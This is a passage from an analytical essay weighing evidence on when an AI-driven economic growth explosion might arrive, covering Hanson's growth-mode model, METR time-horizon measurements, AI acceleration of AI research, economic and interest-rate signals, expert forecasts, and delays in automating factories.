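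Fast factories could affect the date indirectly, because the profit from replacing scarce workers gives firms a reason to invest in AI. But a large reward doesn't show how hard it is to build AI that can replace those workers. The match between hardware and algorithms doesn't show this either, since nobody knows how far AI still has to improve. Anyone arguing for a date has to use other evidence, mainly the history of growth, the abilities of current AI, economic data and forecasts.

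### Past jumps in growth

Hanson bases his date on the history of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. He found that three periods of steady growth, which he calls modes, fit the estimates well.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings of world output |
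|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 140 times | More than 9.2 so far |

If the next jump is as large as earlier jumps, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to about two weeks. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson starts from the economy's current doubling time of fifteen years. Dividing that by 140 to 250 gives three to six weeks, close to his forecast of a doubling every month or faster. To estimate the date of the transition, he assumes that output will double about as many times in the current growth mode as it did in earlier ones.

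The size of the jump depends on how many modes he uses. A version with four modes fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that version, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

The date is even less certain. Depending on the version and on what he counts as a doubling, Hanson gets ten possible dates between 1963 and 2162. Three had already passed when he wrote, and only one of the others, 2032, falls within the next ten years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), dated 1 June, he used a different model and put the transition about 150 years away. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he wrote that it might come within about fifty years.

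Hanson tested his preferred three-mode model by fitting it only to the data up to 1900. He then got a date of about 2060 for the changeover from farming to industry, instead of the 2020 he got from all the data. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

We can also check the model against economic growth since Hanson wrote. At the changeover in 2020, growth should have been halfway between the rates for farming (0.1% a year) and industry (11%), or about 5.5%. The world economy was growing at about 3% a year just before then, and Rob Wiblin noted on 80,000 Hours that growth had been flat or falling for fifty years. This is evidence against the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson used to calculate the two-week forecast.

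The ancient data are poor too. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's figures for early farming come from the same estimates.

Garfinkel mainly criticised a different theory, in which growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger. He called Hanson's three modes the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that early growth followed no tidy pattern. Christiano, who favours smooth acceleration, replied that three steady modes fit the data after 1500 very badly and that his own theory needs fewer assumptions. He agreed that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to show whether growth had sped up.

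David Roodman, who built his own model of long-run growth, raised another difficulty in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. If Hanson's pattern continues one step further, the jump after next could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. Roodman accepts that growth may have risen in separate jumps, but gives significant weight to the possibility that they have all already happened. In an article for Open Philanthropy, he pointed out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can be sure whether the current one will.

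These criticisms don't change the fact that growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it, which Holden Karnofsky treats as undisputed in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. One well-documented jump shows that a large change is possible, but we can't work out the usual interval between jumps from a single case. Davidson argues more cautiously that we should give explosive growth some probability, because growth has risen so much in the past and we don't fully understand why.

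### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

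Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the four-month doubling continued, in less than two years models would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. Forecasters who expect very capable AI soon often extend the trend this way.

But METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. A test can't measure a model that completes nearly everything in it, and finding people to attempt tasks that take weeks is expensive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

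Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

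The other reanalysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), covers 228 tasks and 26 models. Fithian found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases. The same doubling time can therefore represent different amounts of progress at different stages.

Developers can train AI by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Choosing a research direction is much harder to check, which is the larger problem for the transition argument. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

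In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam finds a similar gap in everyday work. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's tests suggest. The length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The growth data cover only a few months at one company, but ordinary office work is probably a better guide to running a factory than coding problems are. Factory work also involves machines, materials and accidents, which neither measure covers.

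### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies report that their models already do a large share of their research work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the number of lines of code its engineers add each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI says the share of its research computing that runs AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors collect these figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

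More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and companies have reasons to impress investors. The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR considers an acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats their estimates as very weak evidence. An employee who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

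METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index also covers mainly tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

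The finding still surprised some specialists. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff thought it plausible that by July Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

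Even if progress has doubled in speed, it may not keep accelerating. In September, Cunningham and his co-authors put the productivity gain from each point of capability at 9%, and the gain needed for the feedback loop to sustain itself at 15%. On those figures, the loop had about 60% of the strength it needed. As a rough illustration, if better AI produced an extra 10 points of capability, those would lead to another 6 points, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. At any strength above 100%, each round would add more than the last.

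Research can speed up a lot while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the loop can also become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's finding of a doubling is compatible with either possibility, and the 60% figure can't settle the matter because it doesn't include Anthropic's newest internal models.

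Cunningham and his co-authors also warn that AI might first improve quickly at a narrow range of tasks, such as software, games and mathematics, while messier kinds of work change slowly. On AI research tests, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to improve a program. But they often fail at complex debugging, which is more like finding out why a chip plant has stopped working.

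### Should a transition already show in the economy?

So far, AI has had little measurable effect on economic growth. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and his co-authors, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These figures may miss some benefits, because people value free chatbots at much more than AI companies earn from them. But those benefits don't help to double the number of power stations unless better chatbots also change what firms can build.

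On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin put to Shulman the obvious objection that if AI is going to transform the economy by 2030 or 2040, growth should perhaps have been rising for decades as computers improved.

Shulman replied that computers can so far do only a small portion of the economy's tasks. They replaced the people who once did arithmetic for a living, and the world now does billions of times as much arithmetic. But extra arithmetic soon became less valuable because other work didn't speed up with it. Adding people to an economy is different, because people can do every kind of work.

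He also compared adding 10 million of the AI chips he discussed to adding 10 million brains to a world of 8 billion, which would increase total computing power by about 0.125%. Machines with so little computing power could have a large effect only where they used it far more productively than people do.

His reply suggests a way to test whether a transition is coming. In the past, doubling computation raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%. Shulman expects that increase to reach 100% or more as machines learn to do more kinds of work.

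A rough version of this test suggests that something may already have changed. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and his co-authors, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. Each doubling of chips has therefore come with about nine-tenths of a doubling in revenue. But a young industry can triple its sales from a small base without transforming the economy, and some of AI companies' revenue is taken from other software firms. The evidence would be much stronger if the ratio stayed this high once AI made up several per cent of world output.

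AI revenue can't keep tripling every year for long unless the whole economy grows much faster. An industry that earned 0.1% of world output and tripled its revenue every year would earn all of it in just over six years if output stayed constant. Cunningham and his co-authors describe the case where AI revenue growth slows as running out of GDP to pay for more AI research. Spending could also slow if investors lost confidence, because AI companies depend heavily on outside funding.

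A transition could also begin with little sign of it in the growth statistics. Suppose a fully automated industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth reaches 4% only after three and a half years, and 30% after nine. Normal growth today is therefore good evidence that the economy won't be growing at 30% next year, but only weak evidence about the next ten years.

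### Interest rates

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to find out what investors expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow and spend now. People who think AI might kill everyone also have less reason to save. In either case, lenders should demand higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that bond investors weren't expecting transformative AI within the next 30 years.

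The growth part of the argument uses the same formula as Binder's estimate of how much people would consume, turned around:

interest rate = *ρ* + *η* × growth in consumption

The interest rate here is after inflation. If *ρ* is 1% a year, *η* is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If consumption grew by 30%, the rate would be 31%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in 20 years, a 30-year bond would pay an average of about 12% a year. In early 2023, long-term American government bonds paid between 1% and 2% after inflation, so investors weren't certain of anything like this.

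The test is much less informative if investors are unsure whether the jump will happen. With a 10% chance of the same jump, the bond would pay only about 3.3%, compared with 3% if nobody expected one. Even with a 50% chance, it would pay 5.1%. Investors value the bond mainly for what it pays if growth stays slow, because they would need the money then.

Critics give other reasons to doubt that interest rates are good evidence about whether a transition is near. Traders may not have thought seriously about AI, and anyone who bets on higher rates may have to wait years to profit. People who expect to die in the transition gain nothing from betting correctly. If most of the new wealth went to a few owners, other savers would have no reason to expect to be richer. Interest rates also change for many other reasons, such as government borrowing, so a rise wouldn't prove that investors expected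 a transition.

High share prices for AI companies are not a clear sign that the transition is near, because investors might expect these companies to earn large profits by selling software to an economy that grows at an ordinary pace.

### What forecasters are predicting

After METR's report, several prominent forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones reported that most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away.

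In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to that happened by the end of 2028, unless people acted to slow it down. He also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. This is a big change from *Hyperbolic growth*, in which world growth passes 30% a year around 2040, though the new forecast is about AI rather than the economy.

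Forecasts by people outside this group have tended to be more cautious. In August 2025, METR published a study in which AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave it 8%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been predicting when the first general AI system will appear, which they define as one that must, among other things, pass for human in a long conversation and assemble a model car from a kit.

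| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | AI fully automates AI research | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | AI can build its own successor without help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Experts in METR's study | Growth in effective compute triples | 20% by 2029 |
| Superforecasters in METR's study | Growth in effective compute triples | 8% by 2029 |
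| Metaculus users in 2025 | AI passes a set of tests, including building a model car | Early 2030s |

None of these events is an economic transition, so the forecasts conflict less than they appear to from their dates. An AI could automate the research at Anthropic without being able to repair a pump. The Metaculus definition requires enough physical skill to assemble a model car, but running the factory that made the parts is far harder.

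The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 don't depend on either of the two premises. Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz expect fast progress because AI seems to be speeding up AI research, and that reason would still hold if factories took ten years to double. If they are right, the conclusion of step 4, that very capable AI will come soon, is probably true, but for a different reason from the one given in the argument. Equal progress in hardware and algorithms won't bring the date any closer if the superforecasters' caution turns out to be justified.

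### From capable AI to automated factories

Even if AI that can do all digital work arrives at the end of 2028, someone would still have to develop robots that can run mines, steelworks and chip plants. Binder's most plausible estimate is that even after machines can do all the work, the economy would take four to five years to double for the first time. In one of his middle cases, the next doubling takes 2.3 years, or growth of about 30% a year.

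If suitable robots were available immediately, growth might therefore reach the threshold for a transition around 2033. "Imminent" means by about 2036, which leaves about three years for developing the robots and for any other delay. If the AI arrived in 2032 instead, the transition would come after about 2036 even if robots were available immediately.

Very capable AI could shorten some of these steps by designing robots and solving problems in factories. It might also lead firms to start building before the technology was complete. Shulman accepts that rich countries often block new homes, factories and power stations, but he points to how fast cities have gone up in China and Dubai. He expects governments to allow more construction when the rewards are much larger.

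Other delays could come before the AI is ready. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and his co-authors cite. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on leading AI companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A three-year slowdown would use up all the spare time in the 2028 scenario, even if the AI then worked as well as its developers hoped.
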